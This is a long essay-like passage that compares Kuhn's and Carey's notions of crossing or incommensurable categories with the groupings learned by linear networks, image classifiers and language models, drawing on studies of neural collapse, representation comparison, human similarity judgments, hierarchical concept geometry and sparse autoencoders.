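If every pattern starts with a strength of 0.001, the pattern common to all four items reaches half its final strength after 1.5*τ*, the split between animals and plants after 2.2*τ*, and the two splits between species after 3.5*τ*. A network with only one set of weights follows *τ* d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a* instead, and all its patterns reach half strength at about 0.7*τ*. The order therefore depends on both the data and having two layers of weights. Saxe and colleagues proved that for data generated by a branching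 tree, broader distinctions always have larger singular values. This explains the order in which Rogers and McClelland's network separated its groups, although the proof does not strictly cover that network because it is not linear.

### Wrong predictions from correct data

Children sometimes believe things that nobody taught them, for instance that worms have bones. The linear network makes similar mistakes while learning. To predict whether a salmon flies, it adds up what each pattern contributes. In the example with seven properties, the pattern common to all items contributes ¼, because one item in four flies. The split between animals and plants adds another ¼, because the only item that flies is an animal. The split between canary and salmon subtracts ½. The network learns this split later than the other patterns, so its score for "salmon flies" rises towards ½ before falling to zero,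 even though every example it received was correct.

A similar change affects how the network extends new facts. Suppose we teach it that the canary has some new property *x*, and adjust only the weights that lead to *x*. Saxe and colleagues showed that the network's score for *x* on another item then depends on how similar its internal representations of the two items are. Before it has separated the canary from the salmon, it gives both a score of 1. At the end of training, it gives the salmon 0.37 and each plant 0.14. Children also tend to extend new facts to fewer things as they grow older.

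In Kuhn's terms, the network's groupings are projectible, because they determine what it predicts about properties that it has met in only one item.

### Two trees that cross

A network can learn a different tree from the same four items. Suppose a second network learns that the canary and the rose live in a garden and that the salmon and the oak live by or in a river, but never learns which items move or have roots. The eigenvalues are again 7, 3, 1 and 1, but the eigenvalue of 3 now belongs to the split between garden and river. The group {canary, rose} crosses the other network's group {canary, salmon}, and the pair scores one third, the maximum, on the measure of crossing used earlier.

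A single network can also be given both kinds of information. Canary and salmon then share two properties (they grow and move), canary and rose also share two (they grow and live in a garden), and canary and oak share only growth. The eigenvalues are 9, 3, 3 and 1. The two eigenvalues of 3 correspond to the split between animals and plants and the split between garden and river, so the network learns both splits at the same time and with equal strength.

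Because these two eigenvalues are equal, the mathematics determines only a plane in the representation, not a separate direction for each split. The four items form a square in this plane. Canary and salmon are on one side and oak and rose on the opposite side, so a straight line can separate animals from plants. A second line, at right angles to the first, separates garden from river.

The table compares the three networks. The last three columns give each network's score for a new property *x* after it has learned that the canary has *x*. These figures come from applying Saxe and colleagues' formula to this example and do not appear in their paper.

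| What the network learned | Eigenvalues | Salmon has *x* | Oak has *x* | Rose has *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants | 7, 3, 1, 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Garden and river | 7, 3, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Both | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The two networks with a single tree generalize *x* differently. One extends it more strongly to the salmon and the other to the rose, although both learned the same fact about the canary and neither learned anything false. They nearly meet the condition that crossing kinds carry conflicting expectations, but their scores differ only in degree, unlike the astronomers' expectations about Mars. The network with both splits gives the salmon and the rose the same score, which is a consistent compromise between the two trees.

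Nothing in this kind of learning enforces the no-overlap principle, even when the eigenvalues are unequal. If all animals shared a second property and all plants another, the eigenvalue for the split between animals and plants would rise from 3 to 5, while the eigenvalue for the split between garden and river would stay at 3. The network would learn the first split sooner, but the second would still reach its full strength. Saxe and colleagues give a more natural example. The properties of being male and being female group together living things from distant branches of the tree, and their network can represent this division alongside the tree.

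The version of the principle that covers only contrast sets still holds, because "Is it an animal or a plant?" and "Where does it live?" are different questions. The network also learns that the answers to one question exclude each other. If we teach the network that has both splits only that a new item moves, the same theory gives a score of −0.27 for "has roots" and 0.37 each for "lives in a garden" and "lives by or in a river". The network learned this exclusion from the four items, none of which both moves and has roots, rather than having a softmax impose it. Kuhn's child similarly learns that no bird lies between swans and geese.

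### Networks that learn the same facts

Saxe and colleagues proved that two networks that learn the same facts will have identical patterns of similarity among the items, provided that each solves the task with the smallest possible weights. In their simulations, networks that started from small random weights came very close to this ideal. Individual units may still respond quite differently in the two networks, much as Kuhn held that members of a community can share the structure of a lexicon while recognising its kinds by different clues.

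Networks that started from large random weights, by contrast, learned to give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the similarities among their internal representations differed from network to network. Those similarities determine how a network extends a new property to other items, so two such networks could give the same outputs for everything they had learned and still extend a new property differently. Comparing their labels for familiar items would not reveal this difference.

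The theory also says something about which groupings a network will learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered data in which a category of *K*ₒ items tends to have a certain set of *K*f features. Members have each of these features with probability *p*, and background features occur with probability *q*. In a world of *N*ₒ items and *N*f features, they defined the coherence of the category as

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*f / √(*N*ₒ*N*f)

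If *C* is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first factor equals 1. A category of 40 items that share 40 features then has a coherence of about 1.26, and the network can learn it. A category of 30 items that share 30 features has a coherence of about 0.71, and the network cannot distinguish it from noise.

This partly answers the worry that researchers have to choose the cut-off between a kind and a mere feature. In this model the data determine a threshold, and groupings of many items that share many features are more likely to pass it. But Saxe and colleagues derived the formula for categories that do not overlap, and a grouping can pass the threshold without being what an English speaker would call a kind.

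### Children's concepts and adults' concepts

The psychologist Susan Carey argued that changes in a child's concepts can be as deep as those in the history of science. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, Carey (1988) borrowed the idea of local incommensurability from Kuhn's essay on translation, which predates his no-overlap principle. She held that preschool children's concepts are incommensurable with those of adults in some areas, including biology.

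One of her cases came from a colleague who doubted this and asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said they did, and that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When she asked whether worms have baby worms, he thought for a long time and said, "No ... worms have short worms." He explained that babies are small and helpless and need bigger creatures to look after them. Worms can do so little that a small one is not helpless by comparison.

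The story shows that the boy's concept of a baby differs from an adult's, but the two kinds don't cross. Adults count everything he calls a baby as one, and they also include young worms. Carey's main case, the word "alive", comes closer to crossing. Children under six or seven often say that the sun, cars or the wind are alive. Carey reports that preschool children think of plants as inactive things, like rocks. If a child therefore denies that an oak is alive, the kinds cross, because cats are alive for both child and adult, but the sun is alive only for the child and the oak only for the adult.

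For Carey, concepts become incommensurable when some split while others merge and the old concepts lose their role, rather than when kinds cross. By this test, a two-year-old who cannot tell collies from poodles does not have a concept incommensurable with those of adults, because adults still use the concept "dog". She argued that young children have a single notion of "not alive" that covers both the dead and the inanimate. At three years and eight months, her daughter found it funny that statues are not alive and yet people can see them, since her grandfather was dead and she could not see him. Adults have no use for a notion that combines the two. By about the age of ten, children also merge animals and plants, which they had considered entirely different, into the concept "living thing".

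Carey considered the objection that such a gap could not arise because children learn their words from adults. She answered that children have to attach those words to concepts they already have. The linear network illustrates a related point, since it predicts for a while that salmon fly, although this is never in its training data. Carey also conceded that she knew of no word in children's speech that, like "phlogiston", adults could not define in their own terms.

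Splitting broad groups into narrow ones is not enough to produce incommensurability in either Carey's sense or Kuhn's. When the linear network separates canary from salmon, it keeps the broader group of animals, so its early and late categories fit into one tree. A later distinction also cannot overtake an earlier one while the data stay the same. If two patterns start with equal strength, the one with the larger singular value stays ahead throughout in the equation.

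Rogers and McClelland's book includes a simulation of reorganisation and merging. The simpler linear case shows one way reorganisation can happen. Suppose a network first learns about gardens and rivers and then receives three more pairs of properties that separate animals from plants. The eigenvalue for animals and plants becomes 7, while the one for garden and river remains 3. Before this change, the network extended a new fact about the canary mainly to the rose (0.37, against 0.14 for the salmon). It now extends the fact mainly to the salmon (0.39, against 0.19 for the rose).

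The network now treats different items as most alike, and the new groups cut across the old ones. It also keeps the old split because it still learns from data about gardens and rivers. Carey's children lose their undifferentiated notion of "not alive", whereas this linear network would lose a distinction only if its training data stopped supporting it.

### Changing the space of similarities

Carey later raised the problem of how anyone can learn a concept that is new in this strong sense. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that it is impossible. In his view, all learning is hypothesis testing, and learners can test only hypotheses they can already represent. If they can't define a new concept using the concepts they have, they can't represent any hypothesis about its meaning, so they can't learn it.

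Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, answer Fodor with standard algorithms from machine learning. They treat a person's concepts as regions of a space whose dimensions are features such as height and weight, so that similar things lie close together. As a working assumption, they count a region as a natural concept only if it is convex, which means that anything on a straight line between two members is also a member. A learner who knows that two points belong to such a concept can infer that everything between them does too.

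Learning can also change the space itself. In Clatterbuck and Gentry's example, the members of one category form a cluster around the origin and those of another form a ring around the cluster. No straight line separates the two. But if we define a new feature *z* = *x*² + *y*², where *x* and *y* are the original features, the cluster has low values of *z* and the ring has high values, so a straight line can separate them. The learner did not have to represent *z* before finding it. Clatterbuck and Gentry call two systems of concepts incommensurate when the natural concepts of one are not natural concepts in the other.

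Clatterbuck and Gentry's criterion, unlike Kuhn's, allows natural kinds in the same space to cross. In the network that learned both splits, "animal" and "lives in a garden" each occupy one half of the square, so both are convex although they cross. The group {canary, oak} occupies opposite corners of the square, with salmon and rose at the other two, so no straight line separates the two pairs. The network can separate them only after it has learned the last pattern, which has eigenvalue 1 and adds a dimension to the square. Clatterbuck and Gentry describe the same remedy for four points arranged like this.

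They distinguish between adding a dimension and replacing one. Suppose a child who arranges animals by appearance, and so puts whales near fish, learns that adults call whales mammals. The child can add a dimension for being a mammal and keep the old similarities, so an animal can be both a mammal and fish-shaped. But if *z* replaces *y* in the example of the cluster and the ring, the learner can no longer tell whether *y* was positive or negative, because both give the same *z*. The learner then loses any older concept that depended on this difference. In their framework, adding dimensions lets a learner keep both systems, as Kuhn's bilinguals do, whereas replacing them can make the old system unrecoverable.

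How the two trees compare depends on the number of dimensions. In a fully trained network with four items and four independent patterns, a flat boundary can separate any group of items from the rest, so testing with such boundaries shows no difference between the trees. Earlier in training, before the network for animals and plants has separated canary from salmon, the two occupy the same point. No region can then include the canary without the salmon, which rules out the group {canary, rose}.

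Clatterbuck and Gentry also argue that names help reshape the space. They cite an experiment by Lupyan and colleagues in which people learned which of two kinds of imaginary alien to approach and which to flee. The kinds differed only slightly in shape. People who also heard a nonsense name for each kind learned faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had the same practice without names. Clatterbuck and Gentry take this as evidence that names push the representations of the two kinds apart.

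They offer their algorithms as an account of how radical conceptual change could happen, and they don't claim to have shown that children learn this way. Saxe and colleagues likewise write that their linear model can "barely scratch the surface" of how people use knowledge, and that it cannot handle tasks in which the right answer depends on context. Its inputs also identify each item directly, whereas an image classifier has to start by recognising a canary in a photograph.

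## Measurements on trained image classifiers

Saxe and colleagues derived their linear networks' groupings by hand. Nobody can do that for an image classifier, so researchers measure its groupings, either by comparing its labels with people's judgments or by checking which pictures lie close together in its representations.

### Labels that overlap in practice

Many of these measurements use ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard training set has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by the relation "is a kind of". The organisers chose classes so that none includes another, which is why there are labels for many breeds of dog but no label "dog". They also gave each picture only one label, so in principle the labels form a single contrast set, as the first of the four conditions requires. The categories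 above them do not form a tree, because WordNet puts "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", which overlap without either including the other. A wolf is a canine but not a domestic animal, and a pet cat is a domestic animal but not a canine.

ImageNet's labels overlap when people apply them to photographs. For example, it has separate labels for laptop and notebook computers. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had people annotate the test pictures again with a more careful procedure. Judged by the new annotations, recent classifiers had progressed substantially less than it had seemed. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) explains that the new annotations allow several labels per picture, and that many supposed errors were valid labels nobody had recorded.

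In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand every mistake that a few leading classifiers still made on a version of the test that accepts several labels per picture. The best classifiers of the time scored at least 97% on this version. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be correct, but 40% were obviously wrong to the reviewers, who collected 68 of these pictures as a test that any good classifier should pass.

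*Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) also revised the labels, replacing the single label per picture with several, each tied to a part of the picture. Classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2, a newer test set, and the 2024 paper on the single-label assumption attributes a substantial part of the drop to a larger share of pictures with several valid labels.

The kinds themselves overlap less than these figures suggest. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it can correctly be labelled both "desk" and "desktop computer", but no object in it is both. Kinds overlap only when a single object falls under two labels, as when a laptop is also a notebook. Because a softmax classifier treats "laptop" and "notebook" as alternatives even when both apply, its disagreement with people about laptops reflects the label set rather than what the network learned.

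### Trees from mistakes

A classifier's mistakes are more informative about its own groupings. A confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each wrong label to pictures of each class. Researchers can build a tree from this table by merging the two classes that the classifier confuses most often, then repeating until all the classes are joined. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that confusions follow a hierarchy of similar classes. It also found that a network's early layers separate the broad groups after little training, while later layers need much longer to separate single classes. Saxe and colleagues' linear network learns in a similar order.

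A weakness of the joining procedure is that it produces a tree from any table. Suppose a classifier confuses white wolves with Samoyeds, a white breed of dog, six times, and timber wolves with huskies six times. It confuses the two wolves with each other five times, the two dogs with each other five times, and the remaining pairs once each. The procedure joins white wolf with Samoyed and timber wolf with husky, so the tree sorts the animals by colour and does not show that the classifier confuses the two wolves with each other almost as often. If a retrained copy of the network had the fives and sixes the other way round, its tree would separate wolves from dogs. The groups in the two trees would cross even though the networks hardly differ.

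So a tree of confusions is no evidence that a network's categories meet the first condition, and two crossing trees are poor evidence that they meet the second. A better test is whether a tree fits the table at all. In a perfect hierarchy, if two classes are closer to each other than to a third, the classifier confuses both of them with the third equally often. White wolf and Samoyed fail this test badly, because the classifier confuses white wolf with timber wolf five times and Samoyed with timber wolf only once.

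### How long training can erase the tree

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers that were trained further after they had stopped making mistakes on their training pictures. In the last layer before the output, the representations of all the pictures in a class converge until they almost match the class average. The class averages move as far apart as possible. With three classes they end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

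In general, suppose there are *K* classes. If we measure the averages from their common centre and scale them to length one, the similarity (dot product) of any two different classes approaches

−1 / (*K* − 1)

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this value is about −0.001 for every pair, so by this measure two breeds of terrier are no more alike than a terrier and a lorry.

Four classes, canary, salmon, oak and rose, illustrate the effect on a tree. Each has a similarity of 1 with itself and −⅓ with each of the others. The split between animals and plants then has an eigenvalue of 4/3, but so do the splits that pair canary with rose and canary with oak. The class averages therefore no longer distinguish the familiar tree from the alternatives.

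If collapse were complete, a network's last layer would contain no categories except its labels and arbitrary combinations of them. Two such networks with the same labels could not have crossing learned categories in that layer, at least for their training pictures. The second condition could then be met only through the labels.

Real networks seem to stop short of complete collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse begins before the network reaches zero errors and increases gradually afterwards. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a standard network that collapses on its training pictures but not on new ones. The network therefore keeps its finer distinctions for things nobody has yet examined, which is where they matter most for Kuhn. The same paper describes several settings in which more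 collapse on the training pictures goes with worse results on new pictures or new tasks. This conflicts with the usual view, repeated in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), that the symmetrical arrangement is often beneficial. Either way, new pictures or earlier layers are better places to look for a network's own categories.

### Lacking, finer and crossing categories

Two systems may group pictures differently because one lacks a category that the other has, so nothing in its representations picks out the members. Or one may use a broader category, for example by grouping all gibbons together where the other separates two types. Neither difference is a clash in Kuhn's sense, because the missing category could be added to the existing tree without changing the categories already there.

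Showing that two categories cross requires more evidence. Researchers need pictures that belong to both categories and pictures that belong to each one alone, in larger numbers than the pictures on which retrained copies of one network disagree. Most published comparisons report only that two systems differ, so we have to infer the kind of difference from the details.

### Where networks and people disagree

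Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison with people, published in *Nature* as *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They used the odd-one-out task, in which a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that does not belong. For a network, they counted the picture left out of the pair with the most similar representations as its choice.

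Levels is a new set of judgments collected from 473 people. Some triplets contained broadly different things, some required fine distinctions within one category, and some tested the boundary of a category. The table shows how often the networks' choices matched those of the majority of people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others, so a network can score higher than this figure. Guessing would give 33.3%.

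| Type of triplet | Networks | Individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1% to 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary of a category | 70.4% to 93.7% | 89.2% |

Networks trained as classifiers did very well at boundaries, which is what their training rewards. With broadly different things, a classifier had the lowest score in the table, 36.1%, and DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled pictures, had the highest. Neural collapse could lower classifiers' scores here because it makes all classes equally dissimilar, but the scores alone cannot show that it is the cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 language models that accept pictures, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better.

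Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give an example with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision networks pick the cat because their representations depend more on background colour and texture. People thus pair the fox with the cat, and the networks pair the fox with the starfish. These pairs cross, sharing only the fox. This happens whenever two systems disagree about the odd one out of three pictures, because any two different pairs share exactly one picture.

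Some of these disagreements may not be crossings of kinds, because the task forces a choice. A network that has no relevant category, or only one so coarse that it covers all three pictures, will still yield a most similar pair, and by chance alone that pair will differ from people's choice two times in three. A score of 36.1% is close to chance, so it could mostly reflect the classifier's lack of the broad categories people use.

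Errors that follow a pattern are better evidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one classifier places lizards near some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds are similar. If the network has a category that includes lizards and certain plants but leaves out most other animals, that category partly overlaps "animal" and so meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first is less clear, since "What does it look like?" and "Is it an animal?" are different questions.

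The study also bears on the third condition, conflicting expectations. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one network to imitate human choices, using 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people. They then retrained other networks on ten million simulated judgments from the adjusted network. The retrained networks agreed with people on 65.7% to 68.6% of the triplets of broadly different things. Lizards moved closer to other animals and away from unrelated groups. The networks therefore acquired people's grouping by rearranging their own, which is relevant to the fourth condition.

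The change also affected the networks' predictions. When they learned new classes from a single labelled picture per class, their accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. That is close to a test of projectibility, because the network has to extend a category to kinds of members that were not in its training pictures. How a network groups pictures therefore influences its predictions about new ones. But a rise in accuracy does not show that two networks made conflicting predictions about the same picture, which the third condition requires.

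### Concepts that one network has and another lacks

Comparing networks with each other avoids the problem of human labels. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces a method for this called RSVC. It starts with the pictures that two networks assign to a given class, cuts each picture into 16 patches, and breaks the first network's representations of the patches into ten components, called concepts. Each concept has a strength for every patch, and the patches where it is strongest show what it responds to. A simple regression then predicts those strengths from the second network's representations. If the predictions for new pictures correlate well with the true strengths, the second network also contains the information captured by the concept.

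They tested the method on a difference they had created by training two networks on bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one duck, the common eider, and so helped to identify it. For the second, the square was equally likely to appear on any species, so it didn't help. The first network developed a concept for the square, a category that the second network clearly lacked. The second network's representations predicted the strength of that concept with a correlation of about zero, although they predicted two other eider concepts well.

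Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of standard networks. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but some important ones did not carry over:

- One network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The other responded to weights and gym equipment instead.
- One had a concept for mixed fruit that includes strawberries, which the other could not reproduce.
- The larger of two networks distinguished whales floating at the surface from whales leaping or raising their tails, and the smaller one mixed them.

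The first two networks compared in this list differ in which concepts they lack, whereas the whale example shows a difference in how finely networks divide a category. To test whether the concepts affect classification, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's actual strengths in one network with the other network's predictions of them, then had the first network classify the pictures again. For important concepts, less accurate predictions changed more of the first network's labels. So the networks use these concepts to classify, which a probe alone could not have shown.

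The study also included a retraining baseline, which few such comparisons have. DINO and MAE, two networks with the same design but different early training, had an average similarity of 0.80 after further training on birds. Two copies of DINO whose training on birds differed only in its random choices averaged 0.89. More than half of DINO and MAE's shortfall from a perfect score therefore also appears between copies of the same network. That share may be an underestimate, because both copies started from the same early training.

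Training data made a larger difference. A network trained on both birds and cars had concepts for the racing stripe of one Mustang model and for features common to Mercedes cars. In a network trained only on birds, two concepts for cars depended mainly on colour, one on orange and the other on yellow. The categories of yellow cars and Mercedes cars overlap without either containing the other, but one is based on colour and the other on make. Kondapaneni and colleagues had also selected the concepts that were easiest to interpret.

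RSVC is better at finding categories that one network lacks than categories that cut across the other network's. A high correlation shows that a concept can be read from the second network, but that network may still group the pictures in a way that cuts across the concept.

### Maples sorted by species or by season

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) used a second method, RDX, which comes closer to a test for crossing. For each picture, RDX ranks all the others by distance in each network. It gives most weight to pairs that are close neighbours in one network but not the other, so a pair ranked 1st in one and 101st in the other counts far more than a pair ranked 500th and 600th. It then searches for groups of pictures that lie close together in one network and are scattered in the other.

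The first tests of RDX again used networks with known differences. One network mixed handwritten 4s with 9s, and another mixed 3s with 5s. RDX recovered both differences, but the categories do not cross, because all the groups fit into one tree. Among photographs of primates, DINOv2 separated tan gibbons from gibbons with white fur on their chins, while the older DINO mixed them. Here too, the models differ in how finely they divide the categories.

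The best candidate for crossing categories comes from photographs of four maple species. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, with a version trained further on photographs from iNaturalist, a platform for recording wild plants and animals. For each network, they examined five groups of nine pictures that were close together in that network only. Four of the retrained network's groups contained a single species each, and the fifth had seven silver maples out of nine. Three of the original CLIP's groups contained all four species. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be sorting the leaves by colour or season.

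The reported counts show that the three CLIP groups cross the botanists' categories. Three sugar maples are in one group, three in another and four in the last. Each group has only some of the sugar maples and also includes trees of other species, so no group contains the whole species or lies inside it. Since the retrained network's groups follow species closely, its categories probably cross CLIP's as well, but confirming this would require seeing where it places the same pictures.

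The maple comparison calls for caution because RDX searches for the pictures on which two networks differ most, and Kondapaneni and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with retrained copies. The nine selected pictures are also only a sample from a category, so we cannot calculate how far the categories cross. CLIP's representations still contain information about species, since a probe can identify the species from them 75.2% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the retrained network. The networks may differ mainly in emphasis. One group of autumn leaves that RDX first identified as peculiar to CLIP no longer appeared after Kondapaneni and colleagues applied a linear transformation to align the two representations.

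Even if the crossing is real, it does not meet the first condition, because season and species answer different questions and a botanist can use both. The third condition remains untested here, but a small experiment could test it. Researchers could attach a new label to a single picture of a sugar maple with red autumn leaves and record which other pictures each network extends it to. CLIP might extend the label to red maples in autumn but not to green sugar maples, and the retrained network might do the opposite. The two networks would then make conflicting predictions about the same trees.

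## Measurements on language models

Researchers would have to train an image network further to find out what it predicts about a new maple. A language model is easier to test because they can state a new fact in a sentence and measure what the model predicts next, as some studies do. Other studies examine the vectors inside the model, or compare the groups that its word vectors form with the categories people use.

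### How a model encodes "is a kind of"

In its last step, a language model compares a vector that encodes the text so far with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two gives the token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) examines how the token vectors encode the relation "is a kind of".

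They identified each category with the words that belong to it, so "mammal" falls under "animal" if every mammal word is also an animal word. They then defined a category's vector by its effect. Adding the vector for "animal" to the vector for the text should make animal words more likely. It should not change the relative odds of mammal words and bird words, or affect anything that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. The vector must therefore raise the scores of all animal words equally. Park and colleagues proved that vectors of this kind satisfy

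**v**(animal) · (**v**(mammal) − **v**(animal)) = 0

Two vectors with a dot product of zero are at right angles, so the vector added to "animal" to get "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal".

The proof assumes that such vectors exist, and Park and colleagues expected a trained model to have them only approximately. The result covers only the final layer and requires whitening, a transformation that rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction.

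Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words lined up with that vector about as well as the theory predicts, while random words did not. Adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The predicted right angle with the parent category also held, at least roughly, for most categories.

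The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, argued that whitening produces them for almost any set of categories. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, *a* to *f*, and whitening has given their vectors length one and set them at right angles to one another. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a category's vector is then the average of its members' vectors. The vector for {*a*, *b*, *c*} has a dot product of ⅓ with *a* and also ⅓ with itself, so the difference between the two vectors is at right angles to the category's vector, as the theorem predicts. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, and the two dot products are then unequal.) The same calculation works for {*b*, *c*, *d*} and *b*, so both categories pass the test even though they overlap without either containing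 the other.

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot set all its token vectors at right angles. Random vectors in a space with that many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction, is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Golechha and colleagues found the same geometry for categories of unrelated objects and for untrained token vectors. Even "joy" and "sadness" were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

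One of Park and colleagues' checks partly answers this objection. They drew the 70% sample separately for each category, so some sampled mammal words were no longer among the sampled animal words. The cosines then moved to around −0.2 with shuffled token vectors but stayed close to zero with the real ones. Gemma's vectors therefore carry information about which words are animal words, beyond the lists the researchers supplied. This supports the view that the model has WordNet's categories, but it may also have others that cross them. Park and colleagues' definitions allow for such categories. They mention two contrasts, one between birds and mammals and one between living in a house and living in water, neither of which is subordinate to the other.

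The geometry may come simply from how often words appear together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They proved that, if this tendency falls off steadily with distance in the WordNet tree, word vectors built from co-occurrence counts separate broad branches first and then finer ones, much like Saxe and colleagues' linear network. Gemma 2B's token vectors matched this pattern much better than shuffled ones did, with or without whitening. A model built only from co-occurrence statistics also reproduced the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues had reported.

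If word statistics shape the categories, two models trained on different text could learn different trees. However, Nava and Wyart's method could not have revealed a crossing, because they gave every noun a single parent and left out ambiguous words. WordNet gives some nouns, such as "dog", more than one parent.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied a model's middle layers and included names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from an item's representation to its parent's. On branches not used for fitting, the maps for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B identified the right parent 93% of the time for organisations, 89% for people, 72% for organisms, 68% for places and 52% for research topics. When they edited an item's representation to swap one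 parent for another, the model's prediction changed accordingly in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject, so the model uses some of this information.

The maps do not always assign parents that fit into one tree. One map placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, while the map for the next level placed it in Eastern Asia. If the other cities placed in India went to Southern Asia, the groups "India" and "Eastern Asia" would overlap without either containing the other. But Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so the error is probably in the map, not in what the model learned about Leping. Their data also gave each item only one parent, so they could not have found a second tree.

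### Features that miss some of their members

Park and colleagues, like Sakata and colleagues, looked for categories that people had already named. Researchers can also look for categories without naming them in advance, by training a sparse autoencoder. This second network converts each representation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and reconstructs the original from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature, and a feature fires when its number is above zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many features at once.

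*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested such features on a question with known answers, which letter a word begins with. The 26 possible answers form a contrast set, since no word begins with two letters. In autoencoders made for Google's Gemma models, some of these categories had split, which only makes them finer. A probe that used the two best features for "begins with L" did much better than one that used only the best, but for "begins with N" a second feature hardly helped.

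Absorption is a more awkward problem, in which a general feature fires for most members of its category but not where a narrower feature fires. For example, an autoencoder might have a feature for "begins with L" and another for the word "lion". Since every "lion" begins with L, the second feature can carry both pieces of information, and the autoencoder uses one fewer active feature by leaving the first off. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in autoencoders with more features in total and in those that used fewer features at a time.

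In this example, "lion" should lie inside "begins with L", but the two features never fire together, so judged by their members they look like separate kinds. They still fit a tree, but the wrong one. If an "animal" feature instead failed to fire for some big cats but not for others, the "animal" and "big cat" features would cross, because some items would activate both and others only one. Hampton's students did something similar when they called chairs furniture but denied that a particular chair was furniture. In the autoencoder, the crossing results from a penalty that its designers chose, so it is no evidence about the language model's own kinds.

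The full list of features that an autoencoder learns cannot form a tree. Features for "begins with L" and "animal" partly overlap even if both work perfectly, since "lion" belongs to both, "lamp" only to the first and "cat" only to the second. Only features that classify words in the same respect, such as by first letter, could be expected to satisfy Kuhn's no-overlap principle, and an autoencoder does not group its features that way.

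There is also no single correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders reveal a complete set of basic features, and found that the lists were incomplete. They also trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders, and found that a feature from a large one often breaks down into a combination of features from a smaller one. They suggest that researchers either look for basic units in another way or choose an autoencoder size that suits their purpose.

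Comparing two language models through their autoencoders therefore requires an additional baseline, because two autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model may already yield categories that cross. Crossing between two models counts as evidence only if it is clearly greater than the crossing between autoencoders trained on the same model.

### Comparing a model's groups with people's

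Researchers can also give a model the tasks that psychologists give to people, without examining its internals. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used three such tasks to estimate how people and several language models organise concepts. The structure estimated from people's answers was much the same across tasks, cultures and languages. Each model's answers on a given task were fairly consistent with people's, but its estimated structure varied much more between tasks than people's did.

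Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed. But the finding identifies a source of false crossings. If a model groups bats with birds in one task and with mammals in another, only its first answer would suggest that its kinds differ from a person's. Researchers need to show that a grouping stays the same when the task changes before they attribute it to the model.

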